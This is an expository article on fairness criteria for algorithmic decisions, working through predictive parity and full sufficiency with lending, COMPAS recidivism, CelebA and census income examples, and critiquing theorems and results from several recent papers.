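Each correct decision has a value of 1, and each error has a value of −1 or −10. If wrongful detention counts as −10 and wrongful release as −1, the best single cutoff is 11/13, or 0.85. With the weights reversed, it is 2/13, or 0.15. The table shows the cutoffs above which the court detains people.

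| Worse error | Single cutoff | Equal PPV, Caucasian | Equal PPV, non-Caucasian | Equal FOR, Caucasian | Equal FOR, non-Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Wrongful detention | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Wrongful release | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

In four of the six cases, the constraint lowers the cutoff for non-Caucasian defendants, so the court detains more of them, even though they are the disadvantaged group that such a constraint is presumably meant to help. In the other two, the cutoff is unchanged to two decimal places.

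The decision rule changes most in two cases. When wrongful release is the worse error, a court bound by equal PPV detains every non-Caucasian defendant with more than a 5% risk, but detains Caucasian defendants only above 27%. When wrongful detention is the worse error, a court bound by equal FOR releases nearly all Caucasian defendants but detains non-Caucasian defendants above 62%. Baumann and colleagues add that if the non-Caucasian group were much smaller, equal PPV could lead the court to release that group's highest-risk members.

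In these two cases, enforcing the constraint also violates the half of sufficiency that the single cutoff satisfied. With a cutoff of 0.15, the FOR is 0.11 in both groups, and enforcing equal PPV changes the FOR to 0.18 for Caucasian and 0.03 for non-Caucasian defendants. With a cutoff of 0.85, the PPV is 0.92 in both groups, and enforcing equal FOR changes the PPV to 0.99 and 0.76.

These results also weaken Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. The same risk estimates have equal PPVs across groups with a cutoff of 0.85, but PPVs of 0.42 and 0.50 with a cutoff of 0.15. Passing a test of predictive parity at one cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the score would pass at another, and the right cutoff depends on how a court weighs false positives against false negatives.

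### Learning the cutoffs from data

A real lender has to estimate the chances of repayment before it can apply any of these rules. Zeng and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, FairBayes-DPP, which works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's chance of Y = 1 from their features and group.
2. Apply the single cutoff c, and check whether the lowest PPV is at least as high as the highest base rate. If it isn't, consider a different fairness criterion.
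3. For each possible cutoff in one group, find the cutoffs in the other groups that give the closest PPV. This is fast because PPV rises with the cutoff, so the algorithm can repeatedly halve the range it has to search.
4. Of these combinations, choose the one with the lowest average cost of errors.

The algorithm does not change how the model is trained. Adding equal PPV to the training objective would make the objective non-convex, so training might stop at a poor solution.

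Zeng and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the distances between each group's PPV and the overall PPV. They first tested the algorithm on simulated data, where they could calculate the best fair rule exactly. One group had a base rate of 0.2, and they varied the other's from 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.6, where the unconstrained rule was most unfair, the best fair rule lowered accuracy only from 0.781 to 0.778. The algorithm matched that accuracy and reduced the disparity from 0.113 to 0.038.

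The remaining 0.038 may be mostly noise. When both base rates were 0.2, the true disparity of the unconstrained rule was zero, but the measured disparity was about 0.05 with 5,000 test cases. An auditor with that many cases could easily see a gap of a few points where none exists.

The algorithm also reduced disparity on real data, with almost no loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues ran it 100 times on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and 100 times on COMPAS, comparing white and non-white defendants. The average reduction was statistically significant on both, with p-values of 0.0004 and 0.00000003. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because all the runs on each dataset drew on the same records. They also don't measure how large the reduction was.

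The results on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 face photographs, are more informative because they cover many prediction tasks. The model predicted attributes such as blond hair, with sex as the protected attribute. Of the 27 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal in either sex, only "young" failed the condition for ordinary cutoffs. The algorithm reduced disparity for 21 of the remaining 26 and increased it for the other five. The table shows some of the largest changes in each direction.

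| Attribute | Disparity, unconstrained | Disparity, FairBayes-DPP | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, FairBayes-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing earrings | 0.207 | 0.075 | 0.908 | 0.889 |
| Blond hair | 0.119 | 0.028 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| Big lips | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.717 | 0.706 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.875 | 0.873 |
| Straight hair | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

All five attributes that got worse had started with a disparity below 0.07. This is probably because the algorithm chooses cutoffs on one set of photographs, and equal PPVs there don't carry over exactly to new ones. The resulting error can easily exceed a small initial disparity. In further simulations, the algorithm became unstable when one group was very small, because the model couldn't estimate that group's chances reliably. Very small groups are also the most at risk of a reversal if the condition fails.

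Predictive parity seems to cost decision makers less than independence, which requires equal selection rates. Baumann reports in his thesis that, in a simulation of online advertising, equal selection rates cost platforms much more than predictive parity or equal true positive rates.

Jiang and Dobriban's later method can combine predictive parity with other criteria. It fixes a target for the common PPV, finds the best true and false positive rates for each group, and repeats this for a grid of targets. Meeting all the criteria exactly is usually impossible, so the user sets how large a gap between groups to allow. On COMPAS and on US census income data, the method kept selection rates, error rates and PPVs all approximately equal between groups. It changed few of the original predictions and lost little more accuracy than necessary.

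Jiang and Dobriban's method uses only ordinary cutoffs and random mixtures of them, so a higher score never reduces a person's chance of selection. The method therefore can't produce a reversal, even where one would be more profitable. The 2022 results show that group-specific cutoffs aren't always optimal under predictive parity, although Jiang and Dobriban, citing *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, write that such cutoffs are optimal for a broad family of linear fractional constraints.

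## The best decision rule under full sufficiency, 2022 to 2026

Full sufficiency requires positive predictive values (PPV) and false omission rates (FOR) to be equal across groups, which is usually impossible with one cutoff per group. Canetti and colleagues got around this by leaving some cases undecided. In 2022, Baumann and colleagues showed that a bank can decide every case if it uses lotteries, and they derived the most profitable rule for continuous scores. In 2026, Benger and Ligett solved the problem exactly for finitely many scores. Both solutions start from the pairs of PPV and FOR that a bank can reach in a single group.

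### What a bank can reach in one group

Let p be a group's PPV, q its FOR, μ its selection rate and π its base rate. The base-rate identity is then

π = μ × p + (1 − μ) × q

Once the bank has decided how many loans to make, μ is fixed. With p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the identity then describes a straight line through (π, π) with slope −μ / (1 − μ). In the four-score example, 40% of the low group would repay. If the bank lends to 30 of the group's 100 applicants, every pair it can reach lies on the line through (0.4, 0.4) with slope −3/7.

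A bank that draws its 30 borrowers at random is at (0.4, 0.4), because 40% of borrowers and 40% of refused applicants would repay. Better selection moves the bank right and down along the line. It gets furthest by accepting applicants from the highest score down, with a lottery at the last score if there aren't enough loans for everyone who has it. Benger and Ligett note that the bank's problem is the same as filling a knapsack of limited size with goods that can be divided, such as grain. The best method, which George Dantzig described in 1957, is to pack the goods with the highest value per kilogram first. The rule with the highest PPV also has the lowest FOR, because the number of loans is fixed and each additional borrower who would repay leaves one fewer among the refused applicants.

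The bank can reach the points in between by mixing the two methods. For each applicant, it follows the threshold rule with probability w, and otherwise ignores the score and lends with probability μ. Both methods make the same number of loans on average, so the rates mix in proportion:

PPV = w × (PPV of the threshold rule) + (1 − w) × π

FOR = w × (FOR of the threshold rule) + (1 − w) × π

With 30 loans in the low group, the threshold rule accepts everyone who scores 0.8 or 0.6 and has a PPV of 0.667 and an FOR of 0.286. If w is one half, applicants with these scores have a 65% chance of a loan and everyone else has a 15% chance. The bank still makes 30 loans and borrowers repay 16 of them, so the PPV is 0.533. The FOR is 0.343, and both rates are halfway between the threshold rule's rates and 0.4.

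For each number of loans, then, the bank can reach every point on a segment that runs from (π, π) to the threshold rule's point, and nothing beyond it. Together, these segments make up the feasible region, which usually isn't convex. In the low group, for example, the bank can reach (0.8, 0.356) by accepting only people who score 0.8, and (0.667, 0.286) by also accepting those who score 0.6. It can't reach the point midway between them, (0.733, 0.321), because the lowest FOR it can achieve with a PPV of 0.733 is 0.341.

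Jiang and Dobriban also mix threshold rules with a coin flip, but they plot true positive rates against false positive rates. The region is convex in that plot because each rate has a fixed number of people as its denominator. However, equal PPV and equal FOR are harder to express.

### The edge of the region

The threshold rules trace the outer edge of the region. If the cutoff falls at score s, the previous formula for PPV can be written as

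p = s + E / μ

where E is the sum of P(h) × (h − s) over all scores h above the cutoff. Solving for μ gives E / (p − s). Substituting this into the base-rate identity gives the lowest FOR that the bank can achieve at each PPV:

q = [(π − E) × p − s × π] / (p − s − E)

When the low group's cutoff is 0.6, E is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the formula becomes (0.38p − 0.24) / (p − 0.62). At a PPV of 0.70, it gives an FOR of 0.325. To reach these values, the bank accepts all ten people who score 0.8 and half of the twenty who score 0.6. Borrowers repay 14 of the 20 loans, and 26 of the 80 people the bank refuses would have repaid.

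Because E depends on the cutoff score, the edge is a chain of curved pieces. The pieces meet where the bank accepts everyone at the cutoff and needs no lottery.

| Lowest score accepted | PPV, low group | FOR, low group | PPV, high group | FOR, high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.356 | 0.800 | 0.480 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.725 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 0.533 | 0.200 | 0.689 | 0.200 |

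The chain ends in two straight pieces. If the bank accepts only people who score 0.8, the PPV stays at 0.8, and the FOR rises towards the base rate as the bank accepts fewer of them. If it refuses only people who score 0.2, the FOR stays at 0.2, and the PPV falls towards the base rate as the bank refuses fewer of them. Everywhere else on the edge, a stricter bank has a higher PPV but also a higher FOR, because a larger share of the people it refuses would have repaid.

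### One pair for both groups

A rule satisfies full sufficiency if both groups have the same PPV and the same FOR, so this pair of values has to lie in both groups' feasible regions. Benger and Ligett therefore study the overlap of the two regions. At any given PPV, the lowest FOR that both groups can reach is the higher of their two separate minimums. The table shows this for the four-score bank, along with the number of loans at the lowest common FOR.

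| Common PPV | Lowest FOR, low group | Lowest FOR, high group | Loans, low group | Loans, high group | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.200 | 30 | 93 | 137.0 |
| 0.700 | 0.325 | 0.250 | 20 | 84 | 137.6 |
| 0.725 | 0.338 | 0.300 | 16 | 78.0 | 138.3 |
| 0.730 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 15.4 | 76.9 | 138.5 |
| 0.740 | 0.343 | 0.390 | 2.9 | 71.4 | 131.7 |

The common PPV has to be above 0.64 and the common FOR below 0.40, because both base rates lie between the FOR and the PPV. As the PPV falls towards 0.64, the bank lends to nearly everyone in the high group. As it rises towards 0.743, the high group's lowest FOR approaches 0.40, and the bank lends to almost nobody in the low group.

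Some pairs of groups have no overlap. If nobody in the low group scored above 0.6, that group's PPV could never exceed 0.6, and the high group couldn't match it while also matching the FOR. Two groups overlap only if the low group's highest score is above the high group's base rate and the high group's lowest score is below the low group's base rate. Each additional group's region must share the same overlap, so Baumann and colleagues warn that with many groups there may be no solution.

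If the bank may treat everyone in a group alike, however, it can always satisfy sufficiency trivially by lending to everyone in the high group and nobody in the low group. Then 64% of borrowers repay, and 40% of refused applicants would have repaid. Sufficiency compares groups only among people who received the same decision, and here no decision occurs in both groups. Benger and Ligett describe this rule but exclude it from their main analysis. A regulator who wrote sufficiency into law would need to exclude it too.

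### Why the best rule lies on the edge

As under predictive parity, the bank's average gain per applicant is μ × (p − c), where p is the PPV, c is the cost threshold and μ is now the selection rate among all applicants. When both groups have the same PPV and FOR, so does the whole pool of applicants, and the pair lies on a line through the overall base rate, here (0.52, 0.52). For a fixed total number of loans, moving outwards along the line raises the PPV and therefore the gain, so the bank should move to the edge of the overlap, whatever the value of c.

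Benger and Ligett prove that the rule closest to separation is also on the edge, because with the number of loans fixed, the deviation from separation never increases as the common PPV rises.

Baumann and colleagues already constructed and overlaid these regions in 2022. For each common PPV, they start from their solution for predictive parity, which gives each group an FOR. The FORs usually differ, so the bank has to apply a less profitable rule with the same PPV to one group to make them match. As before, the bank then searches for the most profitable PPV. The scores again have to be continuous.

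Benger and Ligett drop the assumption of continuous scores, since real scores, such as those of COMPAS, often take only a few values. The two groups don't need to have any score values in common. Their formula for each piece of the edge also lets a bank calculate the best point exactly instead of searching a grid. They also show how to reach any pair in the region, using the mixture of threshold rule and coin flip described above. Baumann and colleagues had mentioned a coin flip only as one possibility among many.

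### The best rule for the four-score bank

Neither paper works through the four-score example, but the formulas solve it by hand. In the table, the low group's minimum FOR is the higher one up to a PPV of 0.73, and the high group's is the higher one after that. To find the crossing, set the two formulas equal. With a cutoff at 0.6, E is 0.02 in the low group and 0.1 in the high group, so

(0.38p − 0.24) / (p − 0.62) = (0.54p − 0.384) / (p − 0.70)

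This simplifies to p² − 1.33p + 0.438 = 0, with solutions 0.73 and 0.60. Only 0.73 is above both base rates, and the FOR there is 0.34.

If the two errors are equally costly, so that c is 0.5, this crossing is the bank's best choice.

| | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan with a score of 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a loan with a score of 0.6 | 27% | 90% |
| Chance of a loan with a score of 0.4 or 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
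| Loans | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| Loans that borrowers repay | 11.2 | 56.2 |
| Refused applicants | 84.6 | 23.1 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 28.8 | 7.8 |

When the bank must equalise both PPV and FOR, its accuracy is 0.692, compared with 0.696 when it must equalise only PPV and 0.71 when it is unconstrained. Adding the FOR requirement therefore lowers accuracy by only 0.004. By deferring some decisions, the bank could reach a PPV of 0.725 and a much better FOR of 0.286, but about 8% of applicants would get no decision.

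Most of the lost loans are in the low group, where the number falls from 30 to about 15. In the high group, it falls from 80 to 77. An applicant who scores 0.6 has a 90% chance of a loan in the high group and a 27% chance in the low group, even though applicants with that score are equally likely to repay in either group.

The constraint also increases the bank's deviation from separation, from 0.20 with a single cutoff to 0.26 at the crossing on Benger and Ligett's measure. The share of good borrowers who get a loan drops from 50% to 28% in the low group, but only from 91% to 88% in the high group. No other rule that satisfies full sufficiency has a smaller deviation, so a regulator can't reduce it by choosing a different point in the overlap.

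### A small change in costs

Now suppose refusing a good borrower is slightly worse than lending to a defaulter, and c is 0.45. Without a fairness constraint, the bank still accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or more. Under full sufficiency, the best pair jumps to a PPV of 0.667 and an FOR of 0.286.

These are the low group's rates under the single cutoff, so its applicants are treated as if there were no constraint, and 30 of them get loans. The high group has to match these rates, which requires a selection rate of

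(0.64 − 0.286) / (0.667 − 0.286) = 0.93

The bank can't do this with a cutoff. If it accepted the 93 people with the highest scores, the PPV would be 0.673 and the FOR 0.20, so its refusals would be too accurate. It has to refuse some people with higher scores and accept some with lower scores instead. One way is to accept everyone who scores 0.8 or 0.6, along with 70% of those who score 0.4 and 60% of those who score 0.2. Of these 93 borrowers, 62 repay, and two of the seven people the bank refuses would have repaid.

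The two solutions are equally profitable when c is 10/21, or about 0.476. The low group gets 30 loans when c is just below this value and 15 when it is just above. The solutions in between, such as the one with a PPV of 0.70, are never best for this bank. A revised estimate of what a default costs could therefore halve lending to the low group, even if every applicant's score and the unconstrained rule stayed the same.

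### Must one group be treated unfairly within itself?

Baumann and colleagues state as a theorem that the best rule under full sufficiency violates within-group fairness in every group but one, because the bank refuses some people while lending to lower-scoring members of the same group.

They argue that only threshold rules satisfy within-group fairness, and that these rules lie on the edge of a group's region. At most values of PPV, the two groups' edges have different FORs. The group with the lower FOR must raise it to match the other's, which moves it into the interior of its region, where it no longer has a threshold rule. In the solution for c = 0.45, for example, the low group keeps its cutoff, while the high group has a lottery that refuses some people who score 0.4 and accepts some who score 0.2.

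The argument doesn't work where the edges cross, because both groups are then on their own edge. Baumann and colleagues mention the crossing as an exceptional case, in which a rule that equalises PPV also equalises FOR, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. For the four-score bank, the crossing is the best choice for every c between about 0.476 and 0.686. The bank would use the same two threshold rules whether lending to a defaulter were slightly less bad than refusing a good borrower or slightly more than twice as bad. Neither group has any within-group unfairness in this range, so the theorem is too strong as stated.

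This happens because the edge of the overlap follows the low group's edge up to the crossing and the high group's steeper edge after it, forming a corner that points towards high PPV and low FOR. A corner can remain best over a range of costs, whereas the best point on a smooth curve shifts whenever the costs change. The low group's point at (0.667, 0.286) is also a corner, and it is best for every c from 0.325 to 0.476.

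The counterexample does not depend on ties, so the theorem also fails under its own assumptions. The crossing uses a lottery among people who score exactly 0.6, but the formal definition of Baumann and colleagues, which they wrote for continuous scores, requires everyone selected to have a strictly higher chance than everyone refused. Suppose instead that each applicant's chance differs very slightly from the listed score, and that a few people are spread across all the other chances between 0 and 1. The edges barely move, so they still cross at an angle, near (0.73, 0.34). With c at 0.5, the crossing remains best, and each group has an ordinary cutoff without a lottery.

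The theorem may still describe many cases correctly. In all three populations that Baumann and colleagues simulated, the stronger group had to leave its edge. With three or more groups, the edges would all cross at the same point only by coincidence, so at least one group would usually need a mixed rule. A more accurate version of the theorem for two groups would be that at least one group keeps a threshold rule, and sometimes both do.

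### Before and after the lottery

Whether a mixed rule is unfair within a group also depends on whether one judges it before or after the lottery. Baumann and colleagues explain within-group fairness partly as giving people who are more likely to repay a higher chance of selection, and partly in terms of the final decisions. These two standards can lead to different judgments when the bank uses a lottery.

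For the high group at c = 0.45, many lotteries lead to the same PPV, FOR and profit. The bank only has to refuse seven people on average, two of whom would have repaid. The table shows the chance of a loan under three such lotteries.

| Score | Applicants | Threshold rule mixed with a coin flip | Lottery among low scorers only | Some top scorers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 98.6% | 100% | 98% |
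| 0.6 | 30 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 98.6% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 42.3% | 60% | 40% |

In the first two lotteries, a higher score never means a lower chance. The third gives people who score 0.8 a slightly lower chance than people who score 0.4. The bank has no profit motive to avoid the third lottery, so a regulator who cares about the difference would have to prohibit it.

Such a prohibition would never make full sufficiency impossible or make the best rule that satisfies it worse. Benger and Ligett's recipe mixes a threshold rule, under which chances never fall as scores rise, with a coin flip that gives everyone the same chance. Chances therefore never fall as scores rise under the mixture either, and it can reach every pair in the region. This means that the best rule can always be fair within each group before the lottery, at least when PPV is higher than FOR, though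 neither paper states this conclusion. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) uses a similar standard for algorithms that learn whom to select, which must never give a less qualified applicant a higher chance than a more qualified one.

The unfairness remains after the draw. With the second lottery, the bank refuses about three people who score 0.4 and lends to about six who score 0.2. No lottery can prevent such cases at this pair, because a rule that never passed over a higher scorer would be a threshold rule, and the pair isn't on the high group's edge.

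The choice of lottery does affect who is exposed to it. Jiang and Dobriban acknowledge that their lotteries can change the decision for anyone, and suggest looking for ways to limit them to part of the population. Under the coin flip in the first column, even the safest applicants have a 1.4% chance of refusal. The second lottery does not change the decision for the 80 strongest applicants.

Some philosophers would say that a lottery can be fair. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on John Broome's theory that fairness is about satisfying people's claims. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery gives each of them something, a chance, even though only one receives the kidney. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome thinks it implausible that the other patient should have no chance at all.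 On this view, a fair allocation gives people with stronger claims a higher chance but still gives people with weaker claims some chance. An ordinary cutoff is therefore unfair, because it gives no chance to anyone below it.

If a better chance of repaying gives someone a stronger claim to a loan, the bank could design a high-group lottery that passes. It could refuse 0.2% of those who score 0.8, 0.7% of those who score 0.6, 23% of those who score 0.4 and 44% of those who score 0.2. The bank would again make 93 loans, and borrowers would repay 62 of them.

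Jain and colleagues also point out that when many decision makers use the same score, fixed cutoffs lead them all to reject the same people. Lotteries spread the rejections among more applicants. At the crossing, a low-group applicant who scores 0.6 has a 27% chance of an offer from one bank. If four banks used this rule and drew their lotteries independently, the applicant would have about a 71% chance of at least one offer.

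These arguments offer only limited support for the mixed rule. Broome's lotteries are for scarce goods, but this bank has enough money to lend to everyone it considers a good risk. It uses the lottery to make its decisions in the high group less accurate, so that they match those in the low group. The comparison between groups is also hard to defend. At c = 0.45, a low-group applicant who scores 0.4 has no chance of a loan, while a high-group applicant who scores 0.2 has a 60% chance under the second lottery, even though the low-group applicant is twice as likely to repay. Within-group fairness does not apply to this pair, and the bank treats them this way to satisfy full sufficiency.

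Other criteria can create conflicts within groups too. In *Within-group fairness*, Kim, Yu and Kim (2023) argue that models trained to be fair between groups may treat members of the same group unfairly. They propose training methods that control both kinds of fairness, and report improving within-group fairness without reducing accuracy or between-group fairness. Exact sufficiency leaves less room for such gains. If the best pair lies inside one group's region, the bank must move to a less profitable pair to avoid passing over higher scorers.

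### Making one group's decisions worse

Benger and Ligett give a clearer example of what matching can involve, in which each group has 100 applicants and the scores differ between groups.

| Group | Applicants at each score |
|---|---|
| A | 15 at 0.9, 15 at 0.7, 30 at 0.5, 30 at 0.2, 10 at 0.1 |
| B | 40 at 0.85, 45 at 0.3, 15 at 0.12 |

When the two errors count equally, the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency has a PPV of 0.80 and an FOR of 0.31. Without the constraint, a bank could reach these rates in group A by accepting everyone who scores 0.7 or more. In group B, it would accept the 40 people who score 0.85, with a PPV of 0.85 and an FOR of 0.255. The scores distinguish good borrowers from bad ones better in group B, but the bank has to give up this advantage to satisfy sufficiency. It could do so by refusing about six of the 40 people who score 0.85 and lending to about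 three who score 0.3.

Accuracy falls from 0.754 to 0.724, and the entire loss is in group B. Group A's decisions stay the same, so nobody in that group benefits. Baumann's thesis mentions this type of problem as the levelling-down objection, which holds that enforcing equality can leave people worse off without making anyone in the other group better off. A few weak applicants in group B do gain a loan, but only because the bank refuses stronger ones.

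Whether equal rates are worth this loss depends on how often people have to rely on the bank's decision without seeing the score.

### Can the bank still refuse its strongest applicants?

Under predictive parity alone, the best rule sometimes refuses one group's strongest applicants. Also requiring equal FOR would have prevented this in Baumann and colleagues' third population. The common PPV there was 0.56 and the base rates were 0.39 and 0.60, so by the base-rate identity the FOR had to be below 0.39 in one group and above 0.60 in the other. Under full sufficiency, the common PPV must be above all the base rates or below all of them, so the bank can't reverse its rule in only one group.

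A bank could reverse the rule in both groups, with a PPV below both base rates and an FOR above them. Benger and Ligett exclude this possibility by assuming that PPV is at least as high as FOR, arguing that the labels "selected" and "rejected" are interchangeable. The labels are interchangeable in the geometry, but a bank's profit depends on which people get the loans.

The assumption is harmless for the four-score bank at c = 0.45 or 0.5. A reversed rule would have a PPV below 0.40, so its average loan would lose money, while ordinary rules make a profit. The result can change when c is below every base rate. Suppose c is 0.1 and the high group has only ten applicants, with the same mix of scores as before. Every applicant is worth accepting, but accepting everyone would give unequal PPVs of 0.40 and 0.64.

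An ordinary rule that satisfies full sufficiency can then earn the lender at most about 23.4, in units of one repaid loan's value after adjusting for c. It lends to about a third of the low group and nearly all of the high group. A reversed rule with a PPV of 0.39 and an FOR of 0.74 earns 29.0. It lends to 97 of the 100 people in the low group but only about three of the ten in the high group, and it refuses all five people who score 0.8. Full sufficiency therefore protects strong applicants better than predictive parity does, but a lender that wants to accept almost everyone may still profit from refusing strong applicants.

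## Computing the rule, and its results on credit, recidivism and income data, 2026

A bank with four possible scores can find its best rule under full sufficiency by hand, but real scores may take ten or 200 values. Benger and Ligett wrote an algorithm that finds the exact optimum for any finite number of values. They tried it on credit, recidivism and income data. The loss of accuracy was small overall, as their lay summary says, but in the credit data the rule would halve lending to Black people. In the US, lenders and employers also may not treat people differently by race or sex in the way the rule requires.

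### Tracing the edge of the overlap

The algorithm takes as input each group's calibrated score values, the share of the group at each value, and each group's share of the population. It doesn't require the data behind the scores or retraining of the model that produced them. It follows the edge of the overlap between the groups' feasible regions, which gives the lowest false omission rate (FOR) that both groups can reach at each common positive predictive value (PPV).

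1. Find the range of common PPVs. It starts at the higher of the two base rates. It ends at the highest PPV that both groups can reach while the FOR is no higher than the lower base rate.
2. Cut this range into stretches wherever either group's threshold rule moves to a different cutoff score. Within a stretch, each group's lowest FOR follows a single formula.
3. Work out which group binds on each stretch, meaning which one has the higher minimum FOR. Setting the two formulas equal gives a quadratic equation, so the binding group can change at most twice. Cut the stretch at those points too.
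4. Find the best point on each piece, and keep the best one overall.

For the four-score bank, the range is 0.64 to 0.743. The table shows the pieces, the cutoff score for each group's threshold rule, and the number of correct decisions out of 200 at the upper end of each piece.

| Common PPV | Cutoff, low group | Cutoff, high group | Binding group | Correct decisions at upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
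| 0.640 to 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Low | 137.0 |
| 0.667 to 0.689 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Low | 137.3 |
| 0.689 to 0.725 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Low | 138.3 |
| 0.725 to 0.730 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Low | 138.5 |
| 0.730 to 0.743 | 0.6 | 0.6 | High | 130.0 |

The best point can also lie inside a piece. Let F be the cost of lending to a defaulter, R the cost of refusing a good borrower, π the overall base rate, p the common PPV and q the common FOR. The average cost of errors is then

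R × π + [(π − q) / (p − q)] × [F − p × (F + R)]

On each piece, q is a known function of p, so the cost depends on p alone. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives another quadratic equation, so the algorithm only has to check the ends of each piece and at most two points inside it.

The amount of computation grows slowly with the number of scores. Two groups with 200 score values each give fewer than 400 stretches, and each stretch has at most three pieces. After finding the best PPV and FOR, the algorithm converts them into a selection probability for each score by mixing a threshold rule with a coin flip, as before.

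### The sufficient rule closest to separation

The same search can minimise the deviation from separation instead of the cost of errors, because the sufficient rule closest to separation also lies on the edge. To find the lowest deviation on each piece, the algorithm again solves a quadratic equation and checks the ends.

The deviation doesn't depend on the costs of the two errors, so neither does the least-deviation rule for a given set of scores. For the four-score bank with equal costs, this rule is also the most accurate sufficient rule. Benger and Ligett found that the two rules differ in both the credit and the COMPAS data, but have similar accuracy.

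### Credit scores

The credit study uses the Federal Reserve data on credit scores and race, restricted to white and Black people. For each race and credit score, Benger and Ligett used the share of people with no serious delinquency (Y = 1) as the calibrated score. They didn't train a model or set aside test data, because the published figures include all the algorithm's inputs.

The single cutoff in the table selects everyone whose calibrated score is above 0.5. Benger and Ligett report the accuracies, PPVs, FORs and the deviation of 0.070. The approval rates and the other two deviations follow from those figures and the base-rate identity.

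| | Single cutoff | Most accurate sufficient rule | Sufficient rule closest to separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8819 | 0.8676 | 0.8659 |
| PPV, white | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| PPV, Black | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| FOR, white | 0.198 | 0.235 | 0.261 |
| FOR, Black | 0.129 | 0.235 | 0.261 |
| Approved, white | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Approved, Black | 32% | 15% | 11% |
| Deviation from separation | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.070 |

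Sufficiency lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points overall, but by about 5.6 points for Black people and only 0.9 for white people. The overall drop is close to the drop for white people because Black people make up only about 12% of the sample. Among people who would repay, the share who get a loan falls from about 74% to 41% for Black people and from 94% to 93% for white people.

This happens because the base rates differ so much, at about 76% for white applicants and 34% for Black applicants. To raise the PPV for Black applicants from 0.785 to 0.912, the lender has to approve only the strongest of them, which it does with an ordinary but much higher cutoff. White applicants face a mixed rule because a threshold that gave them the same number of loans would produce a higher PPV and a lower FOR than the lender can achieve for Black applicants.

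The least-deviation rule is a poor compromise here. It reduces the deviation from separation from about 0.071 to 0.070, which is still almost twice that of the single cutoff, and it lowers approvals for Black people from 15% to 11%. A regulator worried about lenders rejecting Black applicants who would repay would do better to keep the single cutoff than to require either sufficient rule.

The approvals are hypothetical because the data describe people with credit scores, not applicants for a particular loan. Most lenders would also consider approving someone who defaults a worse error than rejecting someone who would have repaid.

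### COMPAS

For COMPAS, Y = 1 means reoffending within two years and D = 1 means a high-risk label. Benger and Ligett used ProPublica's data on Black and white defendants. They assigned each of the ten COMPAS scores the reoffending rate of all defendants with that score, regardless of race, and treated the result as calibrated in both groups. As with the credit data, the labelling rates and the first two deviations follow from the published figures.

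| | Single cutoff | Most accurate sufficient rule | Sufficient rule closest to separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6629 | 0.6563 | 0.6526 |
| PPV, white | 0.661 | 0.645 | 0.681 |
| PPV, Black | 0.681 | 0.645 | 0.681 |
| FOR, white | 0.327 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| FOR, Black | 0.362 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| High-risk label, white | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| High-risk label, Black | 47% | 58% | 47% |
| Deviation from separation | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.146 |

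Under the single cutoff, everyone who scores 6 or more gets the label. The most accurate sufficient rule lowers the cutoff for Black defendants to 5, which raises the share of them who get the label from 47% to 58%. No threshold gives white defendants the required PPV and FOR, so the court would have to add a lottery to the nearest one, which starts at 6. A Black defendant who scores 5 would then always get the label, while most white defendants with the same score would not.

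The least-deviation rule achieves sufficiency by changing only the decisions about white defendants. It gives both groups the PPV and FOR that Black defendants already had under the single cutoff, and the share of white defendants the court labels falls from 24% to 14%. The two sufficient rules differ in accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a court that compared only their accuracy would miss that one labels many more Black defendants and the other labels far fewer white defendants.

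Treating the scores as calibrated is a weakness of the study. Flores and colleagues found that 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants in the low-risk band reoffended. Pooling the races removes any such difference at each score. The sufficient rules therefore have equal PPVs and FORs only in the simplified data, and a court that applied them to real defendants would probably find gaps. The study still works as an illustration, which is how Benger and Ligett present it.

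### Income in California

The income study starts from individual records and applies the rule to people whose outcomes the algorithm hasn't seen. The records come from a US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict which Californians earn more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute is sex.

Benger and Ligett set aside 20% of the records as a test set and trained a logistic regression on the rest, using features such as age, education, occupation and working hours. To calibrate the scores, they needed predictions for people the model hadn't trained on, so they split the training data into five parts and made predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four. They sorted the predictions for each sex into 100 bins of equal size and used the share of high earners in each bin as its score. They repeated the whole procedure for 100 random splits.

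| | Single cutoff | Most accurate sufficient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8190 | 0.8167 |
| PPV, men | 0.796 | 0.776 |
| PPV, women | 0.760 | 0.777 |
| FOR, men | 0.173 | 0.155 |
| FOR, women | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Average PPV gap | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Average FOR gap | 0.033 | 0.004 |

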